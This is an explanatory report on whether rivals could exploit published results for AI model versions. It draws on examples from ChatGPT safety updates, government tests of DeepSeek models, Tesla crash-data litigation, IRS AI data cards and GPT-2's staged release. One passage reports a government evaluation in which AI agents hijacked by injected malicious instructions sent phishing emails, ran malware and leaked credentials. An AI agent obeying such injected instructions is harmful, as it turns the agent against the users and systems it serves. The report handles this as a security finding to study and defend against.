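# Whether rival groups could exploit published data on AI versions and their outcomes

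## What version-by-version results are, and how a rival could use them

Version–outcome data link a particular version of an AI system to what happened when people used or tested it. Developers revise their systems often, sometimes without changing the product's name, and two versions can differ widely in how often they give bad advice, refuse requests or can be tricked. Users, regulators and researchers learn from published records of those differences, and so can rival groups, such as a competing company, a hostile state, a political party, the other side in a lawsuit or a criminal gang.

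A version-by-version result gives the difference in outcomes between an older and a newer version of an AI, such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in mental distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the drop in undesired responses at 65 to 80 percent.

### Results from use and results from tests

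Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* reports a deployment result, which OpenAI measured in production traffic, meaning people's real conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's tests gave quite different numbers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of answers that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27 to 92 percent on prompts about psychosis and from 77 to 91 percent on prompts about suicide.

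OpenAI built these tests around cases its models were still getting wrong. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". (A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.) Someone who skipped the warning could write that the old ChatGPT mishandled 73 percent of its conversations about psychosis. The figure is a correct test result, but it doesn't show how often the model failed in ordinary use.

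Testers can compare versions fairly by giving them all the same tasks, but those tasks may look nothing like ordinary use. Deployment results cover what people really ask for, but nobody controls who uses which version or for what, and an outcome is recorded only if someone notices it. One name can also cover more than one version. OpenAI's addendum reports separate scores for differently dated versions of GPT-5, so a true statement about "GPT-5" may describe a model that users no longer get.

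### Information hazards

The standard vocabulary for harm from true information comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, an explainer meant to clear up misreadings of the paper, repeats the definition. A developer can respond to a forged safety score by publishing the right one, but has nothing to correct if a rival uses an accurate score. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is no response, because the information's benefits outweigh its harms, so calling something a hazard doesn't settle whether to withhold it.

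Bostrom sorts hazards in two ways, by how the information travels and by what it does. Three of the routes bear on AI versions:

- A data hazard lies in specific data. Bostrom's example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen; an AI counterpart would be a table of how often each version complies with a given kind of dangerous request.
- An idea hazard needs no detail. The mere demonstration that something is possible can be enough to set a capable party to work on it.
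- An attention hazard arises when someone highlights facts that are already public. An adversary has a huge number of possible ways to do harm, and a publication that singles out the potent ones shortens the search.

The two most important effects are enemy hazards, in which an enemy learns something that makes it a greater threat, and competitiveness hazards, in which a competitor learns something that weakens the other party's position, even though nobody meant any harm. Bostrom's example of a competitiveness hazard is a job applicant who knew more and got the job. A single scorecard can be both a data hazard, which is classified by route, and an enemy hazard, which is classified by effect.

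The harm depends on the marginal gain, which is what a rival learns from a publication beyond what it already knew or could easily find out. This gain can exceed zero even for facts that are already public, because publication can draw a rival's attention to them (an attention hazard).

### Four uses

A rival could use the results for each AI version to choose the one best suited to a harmful purpose, find a weak version that others still run, learn what works and catch up, or accuse an opponent using selected figures.

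The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ten leading chatbots with prompts from fictitious would-be attackers and published how often each one helped. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Someone planning violence could use the scores to choose a chatbot. This use is possible but not documented, and the gain looks small, because a person who tried two of the ten at random would have a 98 percent chance of picking at least one of the eight. If only one chatbot in fifty had helped that often, the scores would save an attacker a long search.

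An attacker who wants to get into other people's systems cares more about which AI the victims run than about which AI the attacker uses. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published tests of three versions from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four from US developers. Some of the tests covered agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure version, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to derail them. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

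An attacker learns from those two findings that a weakness exists and that many possible victims have installed the affected model. A downloaded model also keeps its weakness until whoever runs it replaces it, whereas OpenAI could change ChatGPT for everyone. Still, NIST describes no real attack that began this way, and skilled attackers could have downloaded R1-0528 and tested it themselves. The publication probably helps less skilled attackers more, by showing them which model to target.

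Rivals can use published results to catch up without meaning any harm. Bostrom notes that companies already learn from each other by watching production and marketing methods, taking products apart and hiring each other's staff. Published scores add to what they can watch. NIST found that DeepSeek lagged most in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best US model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek could use that to decide where to put its engineers, though whether it did is unknown. It could have run the public benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) itself, so any real gain would come from the private ones that CAISI built with universities and other agencies. Published results can also show rivals which methods work. A competitor who reads that OpenAI went from 27 to 92 percent with the help of more than 170 mental health experts learns that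 this approach works, and can repeat it without any of OpenAI's data, which would benefit users.

Using the results to accuse a competitor takes no technical skill and is the best documented use. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the CAISI tests as showing that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) included a similar reaction, that Chinese models "are easier to subvert". CAISI had tested three versions, all from DeepSeek. The security results are serious whoever quotes them, but they don't support claims about Chinese or foreign AI in general.

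OpenAI's supporters and critics can also each quote a true result that suits them, because version comparisons can point in opposite directions. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 percent fewer problematic answers than its predecessor, GPT-4o. But when CCDH gave each model 120 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, it counted 63 harmful responses from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Both results can be true because the prompts differed, the definitions of a bad answer may have differed, and the two comparisons may not have tested the same version of GPT-5.

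In January 2026, Elon Musk told people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT after an influencer claimed the chatbot was linked to nine deaths, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Points Fingers at Tesla Autopilot, Grok Issues*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that "apparently more than 50 people" had died in crashes related to Autopilot, the driver-assistance system of Musk's company Tesla, according to NDTV's *Don't Let Your Loved Ones Use It* (2026). Altman also mentioned that almost a billion people use ChatGPT. Neither man gave a death rate, and it is hard to see what rate would allow a comparison, since ChatGPT use would be measured in conversations and driving in miles. Tesla's crash records have also fed a longer dispute over software versions.

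### One table, three accusations

That exchange leaves out exposure, or how much people used a version, measured in miles, runs or conversations. Without it, a count of incidents can't be converted into a rate. Counts can be misleading in comparisons of AI coding agents, for example. These agents submit changes to software projects as "pull requests", which maintainers accept or reject, so the results come from real use. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, of which 21,799 came from OpenAI Codex, more than four times as many as from any other agent. An agent with four times as many requests as a competitor and half the failure rate would still have twice as many failures.

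Dividing by exposure is necessary, but people can still dispute the results. An invented example has two versions, A and B, and two kinds of use.

| | Version A | Version B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 40 | 31 | B |
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | |
| Incidents per million uses | 40 | 124 | A |
| Easy uses | 18 in 900,000 (20 per million) | 1 in 100,000 (10 per million) | B |
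| Hard uses | 22 in 100,000 (220 per million) | 30 in 150,000 (200 per million) | B |

Every figure in the table is true, and each supports a different accusation. B's maker can point out that A has caused more incidents. A's maker can reply that B goes wrong three times as often. B's maker can then argue that A is worse at everything, because the split by difficulty shows it is worse at both easy and hard uses.

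The reversal happens because a larger share of B's uses are hard. Each version's overall rate is the average of its rates for easy and hard uses, weighted by how common each is. Nine-tenths of A's uses are easy, so its overall rate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 220 = 40 per million. Only four-tenths of B's uses are easy, so its overall rate is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 200 = 124 per million. If B had A's mix of uses and kept its own rates, its overall rate would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29 per million, below A's 40.

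B's lead over A may be due to chance. B had only one incident on easy uses, and a second would bring it level with A at 20 per million. On hard uses, 22 and 30 incidents are so few that chance could easily account for the gap between 220 and 200 per million. Only the overall difference, 40 against 124 per million, is too large to attribute to chance, and the mix of uses is enough to explain it.

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. In a well-known comparison of two kidney stone treatments in 700 patients, one had the higher success rate overall, but the other did better on both small and large stones. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) presents constructed cases in which the conclusion reverses again each time the analyst brings in another factor. So even the split by difficulty may not settle how A and B compare, because splitting again, by language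 or by the user's experience, could reverse the ranking again.

Vaccine statistics provide a real example of a reversal that opponents used politically. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, reports that a former adviser to the Trump administration cited a Scottish table to the US Senate as evidence that the "vaccine is driving massive infections in the vaccinated". The figures on deaths show most clearly how such tables could mislead. For one week in early 2022, Public Health Scotland (2022) counted 13 deaths with COVID-19 among some 1.5 million unvaccinated people and 73 among 3.2 million with a booster. The crude rates were 0.85 and 2.26 per 100,000, but boosted people were older on average. Adjusted for age, the rates were 10.95 for the unvaccinated (with a wide margin, 3.40 to 18.50) and 1.50 for the boosted. Public Health Scotland stopped publishing the weekly tables because of the risk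 of misinterpretation, but kept publishing analyses of how well the vaccines worked.

### Why a difference between versions may not be the version's doing

In the invented table, incident rate is correlated with version, but this doesn't mean the version caused the incidents. To show causation, someone would have to randomly assign comparable uses to A and B, or adjust for every relevant difference between the uses.

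Difficulty is only one such difference. John Swinney, then Scotland's deputy first minister, listed several more for vaccines in a letter, the Scottish Parliament's *Public Health Scotland vaccine surveillance data* (2022), and most have a counterpart in AI. People with two doses were more likely to get tested, so their infections were more likely to be recorded. Users of one AI version may likewise report more problems. Some older people had missed their next dose because they were frail, and people who stay on an old version of a program may also differ from those who update. Officials did not know how many unvaccinated people still lived in Scotland, and nobody has a reliable count of the running copies of a downloaded model, so estimates of its exposure are guesswork.

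Some published results come from deployed coding agents. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that maintainers accepted 68.0 percent of GitHub Copilot's pull requests and 77.9 percent of Codex's. Copilot's received 4.94 reviews per request, compared with 1.39 for Codex's. The paper cautions against drawing causal conclusions, because harder tasks or stricter projects could explain both differences. In most categories, the kind of task mattered more than the choice of agent, with acceptance ranging from 84.0 percent for routine chores to 55.4 percent for changes meant to make software faster.

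Several things can also change on the same day. Digital Watch notes that OpenAI's October 2025 update came with new routing of sensitive conversations to safer models, wider access to crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks. The fall of 65 to 80 percent reflects all of these changes together, so it is unclear how much of it came from the new model.

Tests avoid some of these problems, but not all. *Compared to What?* (2026) measures the security of AI-written code for setting up cloud servers. An early version of the analysis appeared to show that GPT-4o did worse on simple tasks than its results on complex ones would suggest. The calculation left out exposure and compared the model with an empty reference group. Once the researchers corrected both mistakes, the effect was no longer statistically significant. If they had published the early analysis, a competitor could have quoted it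 in good faith.

### The case for publishing

People whom a weak version could hurt need the same figures as people who would exploit it. A small company about to build an email assistant on R1-0528 has good reason to want the finding about hijacked agents, and NIST names application developers and consumers among those at risk. The company is also less likely than a determined attacker to run such tests itself. Withholding the result would therefore keep more information from the defender than from the attacker, at least where testing is cheap.

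Lawmakers also use the data. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), US senator Ted Budd cited the DeepSeek evaluation when he called for more capacity to evaluate and monitor frontier AI. Researchers depend on public records to find patterns that no single company can see. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used 983 news articles to match 214 of 286 publicly reported workplace incidents to specific job tasks. Because news reports don't show how often AI is used for each task, the results show where things have gone wrong but can't rank tasks by risk. A developer can still use them to decide what to check before release.

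Bostrom's own paper contains an argument for openness. When sellers know a product's quality and buyers do not, as with used cars, buyers assume the worst and offer low prices, so sellers of good products leave the market. Buyers of AI systems are in much the same position if they cannot see outcomes by version. Bostrom adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests, which is a reason to scrutinize a company that calls its own incident record too dangerous to publish. He also suggests that when partial information is the danger, the best response may be to provide more.

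That works for the accusations against A and B, which are much weaker once exposure and difficulty appear beside the counts. But by publishing the fuller table, A's maker would show competitors that nine in ten of its customers' uses are easy. A breakdown detailed enough to settle an argument about safety may also be detailed enough to show an attacker where each version is weakest.

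## Tesla's crash records and the fight over software versions

Tesla argued in a US federal court that competitors would gain from knowing which version of its driver-assistance software was running in each crash it reports. The Washington Post had sued the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, for that information. On March 25, 2026, the court allowed NHTSA to withhold Tesla's version numbers and its written accounts of the crashes, but found that the agency had not justified withholding several other kinds of data. The records concern driving on public roads, not tests.

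### What carmakers have to report

NHTSA collects the records under Standing General Order 2021-01, which it issued in June 2021 and has amended since. The order covers driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. It also covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which are meant to drive without a supervising driver. A company must report a crash, regardless of fault, if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. For driver-assistance systems, it must report only serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist.

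Most of a report is routine: the make and model, the date and place, the road, the weather and the injuries. Three other fields caused the dispute:

- the hardware and software versions of the driving system
- whether the car was inside its operational design domain, meaning the conditions (types of road, speeds, weather) for which the maker designed the system
- a narrative, which is a written account of what happened

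NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets, but a company can claim these three fields as confidential business information, and Tesla claimed all three. Anyone can count Tesla's reported crashes, but only Tesla and NHTSA can sort them by software version. CBT News' *Tesla tries to bury the truth about Autopilot crashes* says the Post complained that the public also could not learn the road conditions or whether the driver was actively engaged.

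Tesla makes similar claims about the material it later sends NHTSA. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers material that NHTSA had requested on 22 reported incidents, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), dated sixteen days before the ruling, covers material on eight. Both letters rely on the part of the freedom-of-information law that decided the Post's case.

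Even the full reports would have gaps. The order doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so crash rates can't be calculated from the records alone. Companies also differ in how they find out about crashes. Tesla's cars send data back to the company, while another maker may hear of a crash only when a customer complains. Tesla could therefore report more crashes because it detects more of them.

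Reports can also arrive late. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025) because numerous reports concerned crashes from several months earlier or more, although the order sets its deadlines in days. For example, Tesla reported a fatal crash of November 28, 2023, seven months later, on June 27, 2024, according to a notice from NHTSA (2026) about an investigation of FSD.

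The same notice shows why a regulator wants to know a car's software version. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It developed software to detect degraded conditions and installed it on new cars and, by update, on cars already on the road. Two crashes in the same model of car may therefore involve quite different systems. NHTSA is examining when and why Tesla changed the detection software, what each update could do and how Tesla assessed the effect on safety. An outsider can't use the public spreadsheet to tell whether crashes in fog or glare became rarer after an update, because it doesn't show which cars had the update.

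### What competitors could learn

Eddie Gates, who oversees Tesla's field reliability engineering, argued the company's case in a court declaration. According to Ground News' *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries 'Competitive Harm' Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*, he feared that version details would give competitors insight into Tesla's development strategy and progress. With a version number beside every crash, a competitor could assess each version separately, count its crashes, and track how quickly Tesla was improving.

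The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries 'Competitive Harm' Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* quotes another warning from Tesla's motion, that competitors may "draw speculative conclusions about the quality of Tesla's ADAS technology" (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance system). This partly conflicts with the worry that the data reveal how fast Tesla is improving, because if they do, competitors' conclusions aren't merely speculative. If the data support only speculation, a competitor's engineers gain little from them, and the harm comes from what its salespeople tell customers.

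Tesla could reply that the data are good for one purpose and bad for another, and the arithmetic partly bears this out. Without miles, nobody can use the reports to compare Tesla's crash rate with another company's. Comparing one Tesla version with the next is easier. Suppose that version 1 runs on a fleet of cars for two months, with 30 reported crashes, and version 2 then runs on the same fleet for two months, with 18. The crash rate of version 2 relative to version 1 is

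(18 ÷ miles on version 2) ÷ (30 ÷ miles on version 1).

If the fleet drives about as far in both periods, the miles cancel out and the ratio of the crash rates is 18 ÷ 30, or 0.6. A competitor could estimate that version 2 had 40 percent fewer crashes per mile without knowing the mileage. Gates's fear about tracking progress is therefore the best founded of his fears.

The estimate would still be rough. If the two versions were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. With 300 and 180 crashes, chance could not plausibly explain the gap, but other factors could. The second period might have had better weather, and because Tesla sends updates to some cars before others, two versions can be on the road at once. A competitor's engineers would know how to adjust for some of these factors.

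A competitor couldn't easily get the same information by itself. Anyone can buy a Tesla and test it, but serious crashes are rare. If a reportable crash happened once in two million miles, ten test cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would take four years to produce one. The version data would therefore add more to what a rival could learn alone than similar data would for DeepSeek's models, which a skilled attacker could download and test in an afternoon.

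It is less clear how a competitor could use this knowledge. It would learn from the counts that version 2 did better, but not which software change made the difference, and it wouldn't have Tesla's code or training data. The narratives might help more, because a crash description can reveal a situation that the system handles badly, and the competitor could then test its own cars in that situation. According to The Drive, the fear is that competitors could speed up their own development by learning from Tesla's public mistakes. If they did, their cars would become safer, which would benefit everyone on the road, though it would hurt Tesla.

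The Drive suspects that Tesla's real concern is that people who saw the data might not buy its cars. Lost sales would also be a real harm to Tesla, but a different kind from a competitor copying its methods. A buyer who avoids a version because it crashes more often is using the data for the purpose that justifies publishing it. Crash counts without the miles driven might lead buyers to avoid a version by mistake, but Tesla could correct that by publishing the miles.

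According to TheNote's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*, the Post's lawyers replied that the version was not a secret because drivers can look it up on their own dashboards. Tesla's answer relied on the terms on which drivers share that information with the company. Drivers can easily find their own car's version, as the Post says, but they can't find the versions in all the other cars that crashed, and Gates's argument depends on having them all in one table.

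### How the court ruled

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and if the requester sues, the agency has to prove that one does. Since 2016, the agency has also usually had to show that it can reasonably foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release the rest.

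Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a company or person has given the government. In a 2019 case about grocery stores' food-stamp sales, the Supreme Court gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning. It held that commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to protect it. An agency therefore need not prove substantial competitive harm to show that information is confidential, though harm still matters separately under the 2016 requirement.

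FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a running digest of freedom-of-information rulings, summarizes the reasoning in *WP Co. v. NHTSA*. The court held that NHTSA had to show how the particular company treats the information, not how the industry does. NHTSA cited the carmakers' requests for confidential treatment and its own decisions to grant them. The court accepted these as evidence of the companies' practices, but not as sufficient proof. NHTSA offered little else to support withholding the other carmakers' data, so it had not justified those redactions.

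The argument for withholding Tesla's data was stronger because Tesla had taken part in the case. The court found that Tesla's own submission "fills the factual gaps in the agency's declaration" for at least some of the data. In another case the same court decided that day, the National Cancer Institute had withheld records involving a medical journal without explaining how its witness knew what the journal customarily kept private. Nobody had filled that gap, and the court let the institute file more evidence.

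In response to the Post's argument about dashboards, the court distinguished the "individual data points" that drivers can see in their cars or on their phones from the same information when Tesla gives it to the government in aggregate. It treated the compiled table as information that Tesla could keep confidential, even though somebody could see each entry. Suppose that 500 drivers each know the version in their own car. To count crashes by version, someone would have to find all 500 and persuade them to share that information.

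The distinction between individual facts and a compilation of them is sensible, but almost any useful safety dataset consists of facts that individuals already know. If compiling those facts makes them commercially sensitive, the case for withholding a table gets stronger as the table becomes more useful for research.

The court also gave weight to NHTSA's past conduct. The agency had "routinely" granted Tesla's requests for confidentiality, with few exceptions, and Tesla had reasonably come to rely on that. Because a regulator's promise of confidentiality helps support a later claim that the data is confidential, an agency that grants such requests without much thought makes the data harder for anyone to get afterwards.

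The court then considered foreseeable harm, which required "genuine harm to the submitter's economic or business interests" that would dissuade others from giving the government similar information. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), the judge accepted that releasing the version data and narratives would cause competitive harm, so NHTSA could withhold both.

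The harm requirement has some force. A month earlier, in a case about guidelines on distracted driving, the same court had largely rejected NHTSA's attempt to protect its internal deliberations because the agency offered only "boilerplate and generic assertions" of harm. In the Post's case, the requirement kept NHTSA from winning on the field for the operational design domain, because the parties disagreed about whether releasing it would cause foreseeable harm and the judge could not resolve that on the written record. The court had neither found the redaction justified nor found the data harmless, so better evidence could still settle the question either way.

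The field is useful even without the version. If most of a company's crashes happen inside the design domain, the system is failing in conditions its maker designed it for. If most happen outside, drivers are using the system in conditions it wasn't designed for, and the remedy might be to stop it from switching on there. A competitor would probably learn less from this field than from the version, because the field doesn't show how the product changed over time.

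The court did not decide whether NHTSA had to release the crash locations. NHTSA had withheld latitudes, longitudes, addresses and zip codes under Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy. The judge thought the privacy interest was "at most, barely greater than de minimis", because the spreadsheet entries do not identify anyone by themselves. He or she thought the public interest was "not insignificant". That seems to favor release, but the judge wanted to know more about the privacy interest before weighing the two. The open question is presumably whether someone could identify people by combining the entries with other records. A place and date are often enough to find a news report of a fatal crash, and the report may name the victims.

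The court decided from written submissions whether a legal exemption applied, and did not measure any harm. Nobody had to show that a competitor had ever used crash data against Tesla, or estimate how much a competitor would gain by doing so. The ruling therefore establishes that Tesla's argument was good enough for Exemption 4, but it adds little to that argument as evidence that rivals would exploit data on versions and their outcomes.

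### How the rule rewards secrecy

Under the ruling, confidentiality depends on each company's own practices. If no other carmaker or official fills the gaps the court found, NHTSA may have to release the other companies' version data while Tesla's stays confidential. Tesla could then study its competitors crash by crash, but they couldn't do the same to Tesla.

The test also discourages companies from publishing voluntarily. A carmaker that releases its crash narratives for a few years will struggle to show later that it customarily keeps them private, which is easier for one that has always marked everything confidential. A cautious company lawyer would probably read Exemption 4 as rewarding carmakers that share less about safety, although nobody designed it to do that.

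The concern about dissuading others from submitting information is weaker here because it applies mostly to voluntary reporting, and the Standing General Order requires carmakers to report. They can still choose how much to write. A company that expects its narrative to become public might cut it to one careful sentence, leaving NHTSA with less information. That is a reasonable argument for protecting narratives, but not version numbers, which stay the same whether or not they are published. Confidentiality also hasn't guaranteed good reporting, since NHTSA was auditing Tesla's late reports while granting most of the company's requests for confidentiality.

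Other requesters have fared no better than the Post. In *Greenspan v. DOT*, the plaintiff argued that NHTSA had missed a 20-working-day deadline for deciding on Tesla's confidentiality requests, so the requests had expired and NHTSA had to release the information. His argument rested on his reading of one regulation (Department of Justice, *Greenspan v. DOT*, 2025). The court upheld NHTSA's decision to withhold the information.

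A federal appeals court decided an older dispute differently in 2008, ruling that NHTSA could not withhold key data on major car accidents, according to Automotive Fleet's *Appeals Court Rules Government Can't Withhold Car Accident Data from Public* (2008). The case concerned "early warning" data, which carmakers send the agency so that it can spot defects. The ruling made it possible for consumer groups and journalists to use the data. Some of carmakers' safety data has therefore been public since long before they could change how a car drives by sending it new software.

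People who sue Tesla over a crash can also get records through the lawsuit, since each side can demand relevant records from the other, whether or not the government would release them. Minsky (2026), in *Tesla Told To Disclose Reported Events In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*, reports that a Florida judge ordered a Tesla engineer to disclose all publicly reported incidents in an internal database, in a case about a crash that killed a driver and his 19-year-old passenger. Litigants are rivals too, and often more motivated than carmakers, but a court can limit which records they get and whom they may show. The order covers only incidents that were already public, but a list compiled by Tesla's own staff would still save the plaintiffs from searching for each incident and arguing about whether Tesla knew of it.

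### What secrecy costs Tesla

Tesla gave up some of this protection in May 2026, two months after the ruling, when it released narratives of 17 crashes involving its robotaxis. Withholding a narrative can hurt a robotaxi company more than it hurts competitors. Companies must report crashes regardless of fault, so a robotaxi that is rear-ended at a red light counts the same as one that drives into a parked car. Without the narratives, only the company and the agency can tell these crashes apart, and people who distrust Tesla will assume that its cars were at fault.

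Narratives can also show whether the software was driving at all. Robotaxi companies employ remote operators, who can help a car when it gets stuck and in some cases steer it. If a remote operator drove the car into a fence, the crash is evidence about the company's procedures and about why the car needed help, but it shouldn't count against that software version's driving. A table with version numbers and no narratives would lead readers to blame the software for the operator's mistake. The court let NHTSA withhold both the version numbers and the narratives, and publishing only one of them could mislead people more than publishing neither.

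Publishing narratives is also risky for Tesla. Some may show that the software wasn't at fault in a crash, but others may not, and critics, competitors or plaintiffs could use those against the company. Tesla's lawyers might also worry that the release will make it harder to claim later that the company keeps such narratives private. But if Tesla chose to release 17 narratives anyway, it can't have thought that every narrative would do it serious competitive harm. That is a reason to assess them one at a time instead of withholding the whole field.

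In June 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote a letter about Tesla's safety statistics. Tesla has chosen to publish the average number of miles its cars drive per crash with driver assistance in use. That average covers many software versions and whatever mix of roads the drivers chose, so it could hide a single bad update or a large share of easy motorway miles. Outsiders would need the withheld fields to check for either. Without them, people have to take Tesla's averages on trust, and the skeptics it most needs to persuade are the least likely to do so.

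### When the rival is a taxpayer

The Tesla dispute concerns competitors, but agencies also withhold information about AI for fear of other people. *Tax Analysts v. IRS* concerns "data cards," short documents that describe the data behind AI models, at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Tax Analysts, a nonprofit publisher of tax news, had asked for the cards. According to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*, the IRS claimed that Exemption 7(E) protected much of their content. On October 14, 2026, Judge Cooper granted the agency's motion in part and denied it in part.

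Exemption 7(E) protects the techniques and guidelines of law enforcement where releasing them could help someone get around the law. For a tax agency, that someone is a taxpayer who wants to avoid an audit. The exemptions can be sorted by the kind of person who might misuse the information:

| Exemption | What it protects | Who might misuse the information | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classified national-security information | Foreign states and companies | Proposals to add foreign companies to the US export-restrictions list |
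| 4 | Confidential business information | Competitors | Tesla's version numbers and crash narratives |
| 6 | Personal privacy | People who might identify or harass someone | Names of 35 staff in a federal office that handles claims of COVID-19 injury |
| 7(E) | Law-enforcement techniques and guidelines | People trying to avoid detection | IRS guidance on checking claims for a pandemic tax credit |

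Bloomberg Government's *Court Rejects Request for Employee Retention Credit Guidelines* (2026) describes the tax-credit case, in which a tax lawyer wanted to know how IRS staff assess claims. The credit went to employers who kept paying their workers during the pandemic. A federal court in Alabama let the IRS withhold the guidance, partly under Exemption 7(E) and partly because it related to pending investigations.

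The IRS has even more direct protection for the scores it uses to pick returns for audit. Under a tax statute, no other law requires the agency to disclose its standards for selecting returns, or the data behind them, if the Treasury secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. In *Grand Marina Invs. v. IRS* (Department of Justice, 2025), the IRS relied on that statute to black out one taxpayer's score. The mathematical formula that produces the score identifies the returns most in need of an audit, and is related to the AI models in the Tax Analysts case but much older.

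A taxpayer could use such information far more easily than a carmaker could use crash counts. Suppose a model flags any return on which business expenses exceed 30 percent of income. A dishonest taxpayer who learns this can claim 29 percent, without engineers or a research budget. If enough people do the same, the model stops catching cheats and flags mostly honest people whose expenses are high. Publication would then make the model less accurate, whereas publishing how often each version of Tesla's software had crashed would not change how well the software drives.

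But some information about a model would be of little use to a cheat. The share of flagged returns that turned out to be correct would show honest taxpayers how often the IRS bothers people without cause. So would a comparison of this year's version with last year's. A cheat could learn from a low success rate that the IRS often picks the wrong returns, but neither figure reveals what the model looks for or how to avoid being picked. These figures are the plainest form of version–outcome data, and the case for withholding them is much weaker than the case for withholding the thresholds. A data card may contain both kinds of information, which is a reason to review it line by line.

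Courts don't ask for much proof under 7(E). In a prisoner transport case summarized by FOIA Advisor, the government only had to show "logically how release of the requested information might create a risk". In a case about CIA misconduct investigations, the judge declined to require an actual expectation of harm, though the agency would have met that standard anyway. An agency can still lose if it doesn't explain what it is protecting. On the day of the Tesla ruling, a court found that the IRS had failed to justify withholding another set of records under 7(E) because it had not specified which technique was at stake.

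Judges sometimes doubt that anyone would read released records in order to exploit them. In March 2026 a federal court in Wisconsin rejected a late attempt to withhold records about a man's criminal conviction under 7(E), and was skeptical that "criminals are actually reviewing documents from these types of investigations" to learn how to avoid detection. The same doubt could be raised about carmakers and taxpayers. Taxpayers have the stronger motive to look, since many of them pay advisers to find out what triggers an audit. Carmakers have the staff to read every crash report, and any serious competitor probably already reads the public ones.

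The IRS cards may also be less revealing than either side assumes. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed five of the 225 AI uses the IRS listed in December 2025, all systems that help the agency choose which cases to work on. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that four of the five had no testing documentation, although staff told the inspectors they had checked the data. Two of the five also had no written impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). The IRS agreed to complete the assessments by November 2026.

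No taxpayer could use those findings to escape an audit, because they don't show how the five systems choose cases, but they give the public a reason to ask how well the systems work. The inspector general could read the internal records, check them and publish a summary without the sensitive parts. If NHTSA obtained the miles driven, it could do something similar for Tesla by publishing crash rates for broad groups of software versions. Competitors would then learn less about any single update, but drivers could still see whether newer software was safer than older software.

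## GPT-2: releasing a model in stages and reporting results for each size

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four sizes. The company released the other three over the next nine months, while its staff and outside researchers looked for signs of misuse. They also published test results for the different sizes, which a propagandist could have used to choose one.

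### Four releases in nine months

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word, using text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2's sizes differ in their number of parameters, the numerical values (also called weights) set during training. The largest has 1.5 billion parameters.

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the larger sizes because it was concerned that people would use them "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed fake news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam as possible misuses. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem. It said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

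In May, OpenAI released its second-smallest GPT-2 model. It judged the risk of misuse to be higher than for the smallest model but much lower than for the largest, and believed that many groups could already train a similar model. It also published about 250,000 sample texts for each model and setting so that researchers could build detectors. These included text from the two sizes it was still withholding, so a propagandist could judge the largest model's writing six months before that model was available to download.

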